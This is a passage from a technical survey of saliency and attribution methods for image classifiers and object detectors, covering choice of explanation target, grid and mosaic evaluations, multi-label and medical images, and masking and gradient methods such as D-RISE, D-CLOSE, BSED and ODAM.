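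Both maps are correct, but they explain different targets. The table adds two other targets, under the assumption that covering the dog lowers the dog logit to 0.

| Target | Both visible | Cat covered | Dog covered | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | What raises the score for "dog"? |
| Softmax probability of "dog" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | What favours "dog" over the other classes? |
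| Independent probability of "dog" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | What suggests a dog, whatever else is present? |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | 0 | 2 | −2 | Why "dog" rather than "cat"? |

Multi-label classifiers usually compute each class's independent probability from its logit S with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−S)). The probability always moves in the same direction as the logit, so the cat gets zero whether the target is the logit or the probability. However, equal changes in the logit can have different effects on the probability. A fall in the logit from 2 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.38, while a fall from 6 to 4 lowers it by less than 0.02. Occlusion scores based on probabilities can therefore be tiny for a label the classifier is sure of.

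Adding the same number to every logit in a softmax classifier leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which makes the logit a weaker target for attribution. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that one corner of its last feature maps has the same strong effect on every logit. The alteration badly distorted Grad-CAM maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such an extreme effect. But standard training with a softmax constrains only the differences between logits, so a region could raise every logit without affecting any prediction. A sigmoid prevents this because it computes each probability from a single logit.

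Cai gives what may be a natural example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer when it was computed from the logit, but not when it was computed from the probability. Cai treats the extra highlight as an error, but it could be accurate if the boxer's fur and ears raised both the "tiger cat" and "boxer" logits.

Experiments have not shown that either probabilities or logits are the better target in general. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods based on class activation mapping tended to do better with probabilities, while path methods such as integrated gradients tended to do better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. It makes more sense to choose the target based on the question being asked than on the method's average score.

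### Contrastive targets

A contrastive target makes the explanation compare one class with another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?" When there are hundreds of classes, someone has to choose which alternatives to use as Q.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared three options while repeating experiments by Wang and Wang from 2022. One subtracts the average map of all other classes, which changes almost nothing because most classes are irrelevant to the picture. Another subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. The option Wang and Wang proposed weights every rival by its strength:

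C_t = M_t − Σ_s α_s M_s, where α_s = exp(S_s) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here M_t is the ordinary map for class t before any ReLU, and both sums leave out t. With logits of 4 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car", the contrast for "dog" subtracts 95% of the cat map and 5% of the car map from the dog map. For most gradient methods, the result has the same pattern as a map of the softmax probability, but without the factor that makes the probability map vanish when the network is nearly certain.

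Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted contrast on a bird classifier, using photographs in which the second-ranked species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as supporting that species and blurred the rest. That species' probability relative to the top-ranked one rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with the ordinary map and to 0.76 with the contrastive map. This measure compares two species, so it suits the contrastive map. In another test, on nine ImageNet networks, small pixel changes guided by ordinary gradients raised the logit, while changes guided by the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy.

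Removing shared evidence helps explain why a classifier chose one bird species over another. It is unhelpful when a multi-label classifier has correctly reported both a dog and a cat, because fur that supports both labels would disappear from both maps.

### Grid and mosaic tests

When the objects have different classes, changing the target class should move the map. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives the example of an ice-cream sundae photograph, for which a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The masks for the two classes selected visibly different regions. But *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a picture of a zebra and an elephant for which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the same map for both classes. LRP passes a class score back through the network and divides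 it among the inputs of each layer. A contrastive version of LRP separated the animals.

To test this on many images, researchers join photographs of known classes into a grid and measure how much of a map falls on the right ones. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified individually with at least 0.99 confidence. The score for a photograph is:

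L = positive attribution inside the photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25.

Gradient methods that score pixels, including integrated gradients, did poorly. Their positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. RISE also did poorly, while Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer did well. But Grad-CAM's task was easier because it explained only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM.

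A highlight on the wrong photograph does not prove that the method failed, because in a grid with two breeds of dog, for example, the score for one breed may really depend on features of the other dog. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and computes its class scores from that photograph alone, so any attribution to another photograph must be wrong.

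Pixel gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient is zero for any pixel that cannot affect the score. Occlusion also did well, for a similar reason. RISE still assigned attribution to photographs that could not affect the score, because it credits every pixel that is visible when the score is high, even if the evidence is in another photograph.

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, rated attribution methods on mosaics of two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Their Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so a map with no class information should score about 0.5. The table gives average scores for a ResNet-18 on three of the four datasets, and the range over all the networks and datasets tested.

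| Method | Dogs vs. Cats | Museum artworks | ImageNet | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79–0.97 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60–0.97 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.67–0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.58 |

Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.94 to 0.49 when Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced a trained VGG-16 with one that had random weights, so its high scores depended on what the network had learned.

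Integrated gradients maps may contain information about the class despite their low scores. The Focus score counts only positive attributions, and pixel-level maps mix positive and negative speckle. When Rao and colleagues blurred such maps, the speckle partly cancelled out. On a VGG-11 network, heavily blurred integrated gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the Focus score to include negative attributions.

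A low Focus score can also reveal a weakness in the classifier. In one mosaic, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" scored only 0.49 and partly highlighted a round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of iguanas with the scale visible, or of peacocks without visible eyespots.

### Multi-label images

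Grids are artificial, but explanations are harder to evaluate on natural multi-label images. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, notes that explanation has received much less attention for multi-label classifiers than for single-label ones, and that extensions of LIME typically treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Extending a method to multi-label classifiers can also change what its explanations mean. *ConEx* (2026) weights visual concepts by how much masking them changes a softmax probability, and describes its extension to multi-label classification as straightforward. In a picture with a dog and a cat, however, using the softmax probability would make the two labels compete again.

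*Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel, 2020) compares the two methods on photographs that each show one to ten LEGO bricks, from a set of 85 types. The classifier labelled every type of brick it detected. Ten participants each saw ten pairs of maps and chose the map in each pair that made them trust the system more. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM over LIME.

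This is weak evidence about faithfulness. The participants did not know what the classifier had predicted, so they could not judge whether a map matched the prediction. The classifier was also poor. It got 84.7% of its yes-or-no decisions right, but always answering "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time, because no photograph showed more than ten of the 85 types. The Grad-CAM maps did help with diagnosis, because some highlighted one brick while others covered all the bricks or the background.

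Satellite images pose a different problem, because a class such as "agricultural land" can cover most of the picture. Klotz, Burgert and Demir tested five attribution methods on three multi-label datasets in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025). In one image, covering part of the farmland with a black patch raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. Occlusion would therefore count the covered farmland as evidence against that class. But the model could still recognise the class from the remaining farmland, and the patch itself may have affected the score.

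Area also affects comparisons between labels. LRP distributes roughly the whole class score over the image, so a large region gets less per pixel than a small one with the same score. In another image, farmland and urban land had similar scores, but the highest pixel values were 0.02 for the larger farmland area and 0.18 for the urban area. A reader who compared the raw maps could wrongly conclude that the classifier had much weaker evidence for farmland.

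Klotz and colleagues also measured how much each method's map changes when the target label changes. Grad-CAM scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the three datasets and LRP between 0.22 and 0.29, where a higher score means a greater change. LRP's low scores fit the zebra example better than its high Focus scores do, but the studies by Klotz and Arias-Duart used different LRP rules. Random noise scored at least 0.96, so a large change does not show that a map is right.

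Grad-CAM had the best localization score in five of six comparisons, but sometimes by very little. On one measure, the share of top-ranked pixels inside the labelled area, Grad-CAM scored 0.50, 0.74 and 0.48 on the three datasets, while random noise scored 0.47, 0.59 and 0.45. The two localization measures were also the least reliable of the ten that Klotz and colleagues examined. If one label covers the whole image, every map gets a perfect score.

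### Two labels on the same pixels

A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities, so a map may highlight a real one even when the label is wrong. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) made 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks using VinDr-CXR, a dataset in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 types of finding. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance. A reviewer who only checked whether the map covered something abnormal might accept a wrong diagnosis.

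The maps also highlighted some findings that the networks failed to report. These "attentive" misses made up 51.4% of one network's missed findings. When the networks were right, the share of the map inside the radiologists' boxes was at most 0.153. Zain and colleagues explained only the top-ranked label for each image, which excluded three clinically important findings, including collapsed lung, from the analysis. When images contain several findings, an audit also needs maps for the lower-ranked labels.

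Comparing two maps by eye is a poor way to decide whether two labels depend on the same evidence. Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, propose a test that anyone with access to the model can check. Suppose two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and δ is a small number such as 0.2. The labels have separate evidence if there are two non-overlapping sets of pixels for which:

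- blacking out the first set lowers label 1 to at most δp₁ but leaves label 2 at (1 − δ)p₂ or higher;
- blacking out the second set lowers label 2 to at most δp₂ but leaves label 1 at (1 − δ)p₁ or higher.

The two labels share evidence if no such pair of sets exists and blacking out a single set lowers both labels' probabilities to at most δ times their original values.

To find separate sets, the method splits the image into segments and uses integrated gradients to score every segment for both labels. It divides each label's scores by that label's highest score, then assigns each segment to the label with the higher result. It then blacks out each label's segments in order of rank until the probabilities meet the conditions. To find shared evidence, it ranks all the segments once for each label, blacks them out until both probabilities fall sharply, and tests the segments that appear in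 both resulting sets.

In one photograph, VGG-16 gave "baseball" a probability of 0.513 and "ballplayer" 0.484. Blacking out 19 segments lowered "baseball" to 0.098 and raised "ballplayer" to 0.797, and blacking out a different set did the opposite. In a photograph of a dog, the top labels were "Rhodesian ridgeback" at 0.628 and "Labrador retriever" at 0.160. Blacking out nine segments lowered both probabilities, to 0.0008 and 0.0135, so both labels referred to the same animal.

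A user can check a claim of separate evidence just by running the model on the two altered images. Shared evidence is harder to confirm because it requires ruling out every possible pair of separate pixel sets. Mummani and colleagues use a faster approximate check and demonstrate the method on sample ImageNet images with three networks.

Using softmax probabilities weakens the test for separate evidence. In the two-class example, suppose blacking out some pixels lowers the dog logit from 2 to −2 and the cat logit from 2 to 1. The cat probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95, which satisfies this half of the test even though blacking out the pixels also removed evidence for the cat. Checking the logits as well would reveal that loss.

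Two labels can share evidence and both be correct. A multi-label classifier can correctly report "dog" and "animal" from the same pixels, although the same dog cannot be both a purebred ridgeback and a purebred Labrador. Labels that often occur together can also share evidence. Klotz and colleagues give the example of ships and sea, where the water may help a classifier recognise a ship.

### Several instances of one class

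When a photograph contains two dogs, none of the targets above can explain how the classifier recognised just one of them, because it has no separate score for each dog. If either dog alone is enough for a full "dog" score, hiding one at a time leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both dogs zero, while Shapley values split the score equally between them. Both results describe the class score correctly, but neither explains how the classifier recognised a particular dog.

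A map may also divide the class score wrongly between objects of the same class. In the DiFull evaluation, Rao and colleagues placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the grid and explained a score that depended on only one of them. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole grid. LayerCAM, which does not average them, did not have this problem.

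Klotz and colleagues cite a satellite image of five airplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one. On chest X-rays, where the same abnormality can appear in both lungs, Grad-CAM often draws one large patch over both places and the healthy tissue between them. Neither the number of bright patches nor their brightness reliably indicates how many objects contributed to the score.

When an image contains two dogs, covering one of them shows whether the class score depends on that dog while the other is visible. To explain why a model recognized one particular dog, the score being explained has to come from a model that scores objects separately, such as a detector.

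## Explaining one detected object by masking: D-RISE and its successors

Masking methods such as RISE and LIME need a score for the same target from every masked image, but a detector returns a new list of boxes each time, which may contain no clear match for the original detection. Tracking one proposal across all the runs doesn't solve this, because a small change to the image can cause a different proposal to detect the same object. A masking method for detectors therefore needs a rule for measuring how much of the original detection remains.

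### How D-RISE scores a masked image

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) compares the original detection with every proposal for the masked image and keeps the best match. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compute the map as follows:

1. Describe the target detection by its box L_t and its class probabilities P_t.
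2. Make N random masks in the same way as RISE, and multiply the image by each one.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and collect its proposals. Proposal j has a box L_j, class probabilities P_j and an objectness score O_j.
4. Compute the similarity of each proposal to the target: s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j.
5. Take the highest similarity for masked image i as the weight w_i of its mask M_i.
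6. Add up the weighted masks to get the map: H = Σ_i w_i M_i.

The cosine similarity, cos(P_t, P_j), is 1 if the two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. D-RISE leaves out the objectness factor for Faster R-CNN, whose final boxes have no objectness score.

Suppose a detector has found a dog, and one masked image produces these two proposals:

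| Proposal | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted box, still mostly "dog" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.648 |
| Nearly identical box, mostly "cat" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.171 |

The mask gets a weight of 0.648. Because D-RISE multiplies the factors, the second proposal's better fit cannot make up for its wrong class. If this mask left the dog's head visible, each pixel of the head gains 0.648. Another mask might hide the head and get a weight of only 0.12, which is added to the pixels that mask left visible. After thousands of masks, the head has accumulated more weight than the background and is bright in the map.

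### Many detections at once, and objects the detector missed

The masked images do not depend on which detection is being explained, so a program can run the detector once on each masked image, store the proposals, and compare them with every target. Each additional detection requires another set of similarities but no extra detector runs.

The target can also be an object that the detector missed. A user draws a box around the object and gives the correct label a class probability of 1. D-RISE then shows which regions bring the detector's proposals closest to that box and label. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that their detector missed. The map highlighted the straps, so the detector did respond to part of the backpack. They suggest that such failures probably occur at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A map with no relevant highlight would suggest that the detector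 had never learned the necessary features.

Explaining missed objects requires access to the detector's weak proposals. If a web service returns only boxes above a confidence threshold, a missed object will have a similarity of zero in most runs, and its map will be nearly blank. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) lowered the threshold to 0.001 before applying D-RISE to pedestrians, because a normal threshold would have removed the weakest detections.

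To explain a wrong detection, a user can make one map for the predicted box and another for the correct one, then subtract one from the other. In one photograph, the difference showed that an umbrella's handle had caused the detector to draw too large a box. In another, the detector had labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference suggested that the surroundings had caused the error.

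### Different changes can give the same score

D-RISE combines all changes to a detection into one number. The next table uses invented values for a dog whose original detection has a similarity of 0.90 to the target.

| Effect of the mask | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The box shrinks to half the dog | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
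| The class shifts towards "cat" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| The detector is less sure that there is an object | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The dog's box disappears, and an overlapping dog's box is the best match | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

All four changes halve the weight of the mask, so the map does not show whether a region helps locate the edge of the box or identify the animal. The last row matters mainly when dogs stand close together, because the box of a dog standing well apart has an IoU of zero with the target. Storing the winning proposal's three factors separately would show which one changed, without running the detector again.

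Cosine similarity can also stay high when the detector becomes less confident in the class. If the target gives "dog" a probability of 1 and a proposal gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "car", their cosine similarity is still 0.88. In detectors that give each class an independent probability, halving all the probabilities doesn't change the cosine similarity.

### Settings and test results

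Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, each made from a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell had a 50% chance of staying visible. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, explaining all the detections in an image took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. A finer 30 by 30 grid gave more detail but also more speckle, because it needs more masks for a good estimate. The open-source version described in xaitk-saliency's *Tutorial* has the same three settings, but the example there uses only 200 masks and an 8 by 8 grid, which should give a rougher map.

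The team compared D-RISE with two methods that explain only the detection's class probability. They tested all three on every YOLOv3 detection in the 2017 validation images of COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes.

| Method | Pointing game, within the object's outline | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.520 | 0.456 | 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.076 |
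| D-RISE | 0.846 | 0.562 | 0.044 |

The insertion and deletion tests tracked the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to make its maps. This gives D-RISE an advantage over methods that explain only the class, but its deletion score was barely better than that of input gradients. D-RISE also passed a weight-randomization test, because its maps became unintelligible when the detector had random weights.

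Deletion scores are hard to compare between detections because each curve starts at the strength of its detection. If one detection starts at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and both lose the same proportion at every step, the first has four times the area under its curve. A smaller area normally counts as better, so the weaker detection seems to have the better map.

Florez-Zela measured this effect on 600 detections by a YOLOv8 model, half from each of the driving datasets PIE and JAAD. The rank correlation between a detection's starting strength and its D-RISE deletion score was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. Among detections of similar strength, the PIE maps still had worse deletion scores in the middle of the strength range, by 0.034 to 0.048. A good average deletion score on one dataset may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same detector.

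### The planted-marker test

To check D-RISE against a known cue, Petsiuk and colleagues placed a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in COCO and a yellow dot at the top right corner of every stop sign's. They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On test images without dots, its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected. This is evidence, independent of D-RISE, that the detector relied on the dots.

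The team next moved the dots around. A blue dot on an empty background made the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In the same picture, the detector labelled the real hydrant a bottle, and the map for that mistake highlighted the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle top. In an example from the supplement to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, a yellow dot on a blue sign below a real stop sign made the detector report a second, false stop sign. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, while the map for the real stop sign did not.

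The stop-sign example is the most convincing because the two maps come from the same image and differ as they should. However, the team shows only individual images and doesn't report how often the maps found the dot. The test also covers only a compact cue.

The dots also appeared in average maps. The team made these by cropping every detection of a class with some of its surroundings, scaling the crops to the same size and averaging their maps. The average for hydrants had a bright spot at the top left corner. An engineer could notice such a spot without knowing in advance what to look for.

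### Evidence outside the box

Average maps for a normally trained detector revealed a cue that nobody had planted. For sinks, the area above the box was unusually bright, and the team then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. The tap is above the sink in most pictures, so the detector had learned to use it. Individual maps for skis also highlighted the poles. Inside the boxes, the evidence was uneven. The map for a laptop concentrated on the Apple logo, and the average map for people was brightest on the upper body.

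In a user study, Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether people prefer a better detector's maps. They chose 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and the much less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny had detected correctly. For each object, five online workers from a pool of 32 compared the two D-RISE maps without knowing which detector each came from. The workers favoured the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the weaker one's in 27.4%. However, they judged only how reasonable the maps looked, and a weaker detector might really use less sensible evidence.

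### SODEx: turning one detection into a classifier

SODEx (Surrogate Object Detection Explainer) lets existing classifier methods explain a detector. Sejr, Schneider-Kamp and Ayoub (2021), in *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME*, wrap the detector in a small program that returns one number for each masked image:

1. Run the detector and keep the boxes that have the same class as the target and an IoU with it above 0.4.
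2. Choose the box with the highest IoU and return its class score.
3. If no box qualifies, return 0.

LIME then treats this program as an ordinary classifier. Its map has positive and negative scores, which D-RISE's does not.

SODEx separates confidence from box position more cleanly than D-RISE, but its IoU threshold makes the score jump. If a dog's class score stays at 0.9 while its box moves, SODEx returns 0.9 for an IoU of 0.41 and 0 for 0.39. Above the threshold, the score doesn't depend on how well the box fits, so SODEx cannot explain the position of the box's edges. Sejr and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen box may belong to a different object.

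When applied to a YOLOv4 detector fine-tuned to find people, SODEx often rated arms and legs as the most important regions, more often than faces. A second person close behind the first tended to count against the detection. For every person detected, pixels inside the box were more important on average than pixels outside it, by a factor of up to nearly four.

This appears to conflict with the D-RISE findings on taps and ski poles, but context could have helped little in the SODEx test. The detector had only one class, and a person filled between a third and two thirds of every image. A person that large is easy to recognise without the background, whereas skis are thin and often partly buried in snow.

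### Masks that fit the objects: D-CLOSE and D-CRISP

D-RISE uses grid masks with the same cell size for every object. In an image 640 pixels wide, a 16-column grid has cells 40 pixels wide, so a bird 30 pixels across may fit inside one cell while a bus covers dozens. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that D-RISE therefore needs separate tuning for each object, which isn't practical when an image contains many.

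Their method, D-CLOSE, keeps D-RISE's similarity score but builds masks from superpixels at five scales:

1. Divide the image into about 150, 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 superpixels.
2. At each scale, run the detector on 800 masked images and add up the masks weighted by similarity.
3. Divide each pixel's total by the number of masks that left it visible, so that pixels don't seem important just because they were visible more often.
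4. Combine the five maps S_1 to S_5, starting with A_1 = (S_1 + S_2) · S_2 and continuing with A_k = (A_(k−1) + S_(k+1)) · S_(k+1).

The repeated multiplication in the last step increases contrast. Suppose a pixel on the object scores 0.6 at every scale and a background pixel scores 0.4. The ratio between them is 1.5 in each separate map. The formula keeps the two pixels in the same order but gives them 0.86 and 0.27 in the final map, a ratio of 3.2.

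Truong and colleagues tested the steps separately, using YOLOX on COCO. Their overall score is insertion minus deletion, in percentage points.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Share of the map inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 76.9 | 11.2% |
| Superpixel masks only | 87.3 | 12.3% |
| Superpixels and division by visibility | 87.4 | 13.4% |
| Full D-CLOSE | 88.1 | 35.5% |

Superpixels account for nearly all of the gain in insertion and deletion. Multiplying the maps together nearly triples the share of attribution inside the box but adds less than one point to the insertion and deletion score. The full method's maps therefore look cleaner mostly because they have more contrast, not because they identify much better evidence.

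D-CLOSE outperformed D-RISE for objects of all sizes. It raised the insertion score from 83% to 92% for small objects and from 64% to 79% for large ones. It was also faster, taking 70 seconds per object instead of 99, partly because it used 4,000 masks instead of 5,000.

Superpixels also have drawbacks, since they must be recomputed for each image and can join the object to its background. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) therefore mixes superpixel masks with random grid masks, which can be generated once and reused on every image. A setting α fixes the share of grid masks.

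Andres and Del Ser compared four methods on COCO, using YOLOv8 detections with confidence above 0.7. One of the four, D-MFPP, uses superpixels at several scales without D-CLOSE's multiplication. Each cell gives the result with 5,000 masks, then with 500.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.228, 0.255 | 0.831, 0.802 | 0.911, 0.736 | 13%, 13% |
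| D-MFPP | 0.118, 0.137 | 0.858, 0.853 | 0.984, 0.968 | 14%, 14% |
| D-CLOSE | 0.139, 0.146 | 0.856, 0.853 | 0.974, 0.961 | 48%, 38% |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 0.119, 0.139 | 0.859, 0.850 | 0.974, 0.915 | 14%, 14% |

With 500 masks, all three newer methods did better on every measure than D-RISE with 5,000. For someone who can run the detector only a few hundred times, the type of mask matters more than the choice among the newer methods. D-CRISP has a small advantage over D-MFPP, mainly because its masks take less time to generate. Random masks took about 78 seconds to generate, but this was done only once for the whole collection. The saving is limited because D-CRISP scored best with only a quarter of its masks random, and the detector still has to process every masked image.

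Random masks might still be useful, judging by one photograph in which YOLOv8 detected a person's reflection in a mirror. The person took up less than about a third of the glass. The superpixel methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, while D-RISE mainly highlighted the head. The D-RISE map looks more sensible, though the detector may also have used the mirror.

Even with better masks, these methods are limited because they score each region separately and do not optimise which group of regions to restore first, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out.

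### BSED: evidence for and against a detection

Like RISE, D-RISE gives a positive value even to a region that never affects the score. BSED (Baseline Shapley-based Explainable Detector) subtracts what happens when the region is hidden. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, estimate a region's value at a given masking rate as:

[ mean(f · M) − mean(f) · mean(M) ] / [ mean(M) · (1 − mean(M)) ]

Here f is the target score of a masked image, M is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the means run over all masks. The formula equals the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. In an invented example with half of the regions visible:

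| Region | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | BSED value at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Sky | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Horse beside the dog | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

D-RISE would score these regions in proportion to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, so the sky would look like weak evidence for the detection and the horse like slightly weaker evidence. BSED gives the sky a score of zero and marks the horse as evidence against the detection.

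BSED repeats the calculation with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image visible and averages the results. These four rates roughly stand in for the full range of set sizes, to which a Shapley value gives equal total weight. Using several rates also makes BSED less dependent than D-RISE on the choice of a single rate. Kuroki and Yamasaki show that D-RISE maps of the same detection can change greatly with the share of visible cells, because hiding too much of a difficult object makes nearly all the scores low and uninformative.

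BSED also replaces the cosine similarity with the proposal's probability for the target class. The proposal with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then gets 0.6 for its class instead of 0.88. Changes in the other classes' probabilities matter only if they affect the "dog" probability.

Kuroki and Yamasaki used this new score for both methods when comparing them on a tenth of COCO's validation images, with detections from a small YOLOv5 model.

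| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Share inside box | Average error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.636 | 0.035 | 0.205 | not applicable |
| BSED, one rate | 0.642 | 0.037 | 0.211 | 0.511 |
| BSED, two rates | 0.660 | 0.034 | 0.227 | 0.298 |
| BSED, four rates | 0.667 | 0.034 | 0.244 | 0.184 |

With one rate, BSED is about as good as D-RISE at ranking regions, so most of its gain comes from using several rates. Using several rates takes longer, with one map requiring 174 seconds on a V100, compared with 47 for D-RISE. The last column shows the difference between the sum of the values and the detection's score. For exact Shapley values, this difference would be zero if an empty image scored zero. An average error of 0.184 is large for a score that cannot exceed 1, so a BSED value of 0.1 should not be read as exactly 0.1 of the score.

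Researchers can use the negative values to choose which pixels to cover in an experiment. The YOLOv5 model had missed a person in one photograph, and BSED marked parts of the background as evidence against that person. After Kuroki and Yamasaki blacked out a few of those pixels, the model detected the person. In another photograph it had labelled a dog a horse, and blacking out a few negative pixels corrected the label. These edits confirm that covering the pixels raises the score, but the black patches also add edges and contrast, so the edits do not prove that the original background caused the mistakes.

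### FSOD: training a network to draw the map

All of these methods run the detector hundreds or thousands of times for each new image. *Fast Explanation Using Shapley Value for Object Detection* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2024) introduces FSOD, which does most of that work in advance by training a separate network to estimate the map directly. According to Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, this network receives a feature map of the image and a query map that marks the target object, and it learns from randomly masked images.

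*FastSHAP* (2021) had already used a learned explainer for classifiers. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce a weighted squared error, based on the same kind of regression as KernelSHAP, and doesn't require correct Shapley values. The trained explainer estimates all the Shapley values for a new image in a single pass.

A trained explainer saves the most time when someone needs maps for many images, because it only has to be trained once. But the explainer is itself a neural network, so its estimates may be poor for scenes unlike its training images. D-RISE and BSED run the detector on masked versions of the image they explain, so they are useful for checking a sample of the explainer's maps, especially those for unusual scenes.

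## Explaining one detected or segmented object with gradients

Gradient methods explain a detection with one forward and one backward pass, whereas masking methods run the detector thousands of times. Gradient methods also need no rule for matching boxes across runs, because they differentiate the original detection's score. However, the gradient does not pass through non-maximum suppression, so these maps cannot explain why a detector kept one box and deleted a near-duplicate.

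### Why Grad-CAM highlights both dogs

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each occupying one cell of a feature map, and one channel responds to dogs' faces with an activation of 3 in both cells. The score of the left dog's detection has a gradient of 1 at the left cell and 0 at the right cell.

Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 1 at the left dog and 0 at the right, to get a channel weight of 0.5. It then multiplies both activations, which are 3, by this weight, so each dog gets 1.5 even though the right dog had no effect on the score. Starting from one detection's score is therefore not enough to isolate that object, because averaging discards the gradient's position. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell's activation by the gradient at that cell, which gives 3 for the left dog and 0 for the right.

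This works because detectors predict each box mostly from nearby cells. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage reads only the features inside a proposal. Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025) found in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* that highlights for this detector stay inside the box and look rectangular. The detector may still have used the surroundings, because each cell draws on a much wider area of the image, and evidence from outside the box can reach the score through cells inside it.

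### ODAM: one map for each predicted number

ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), which Zhao and Chan (2023) introduced in *ODAM*, smooths the gradients before multiplying:

w_k = Φ(∂Y/∂A_k)

H = ReLU(Σ_k w_k ∘ A_k)

Here Y is any number that the detector predicts for the object, A_k is the feature map of channel k, and ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Φ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the object's size. Without the blur, the formula matches HiResCAM's. The blur reduces speckle but spreads some credit to neighbouring cells. If it changed the gradients from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2, the two dogs would get 2.4 and 0.6.

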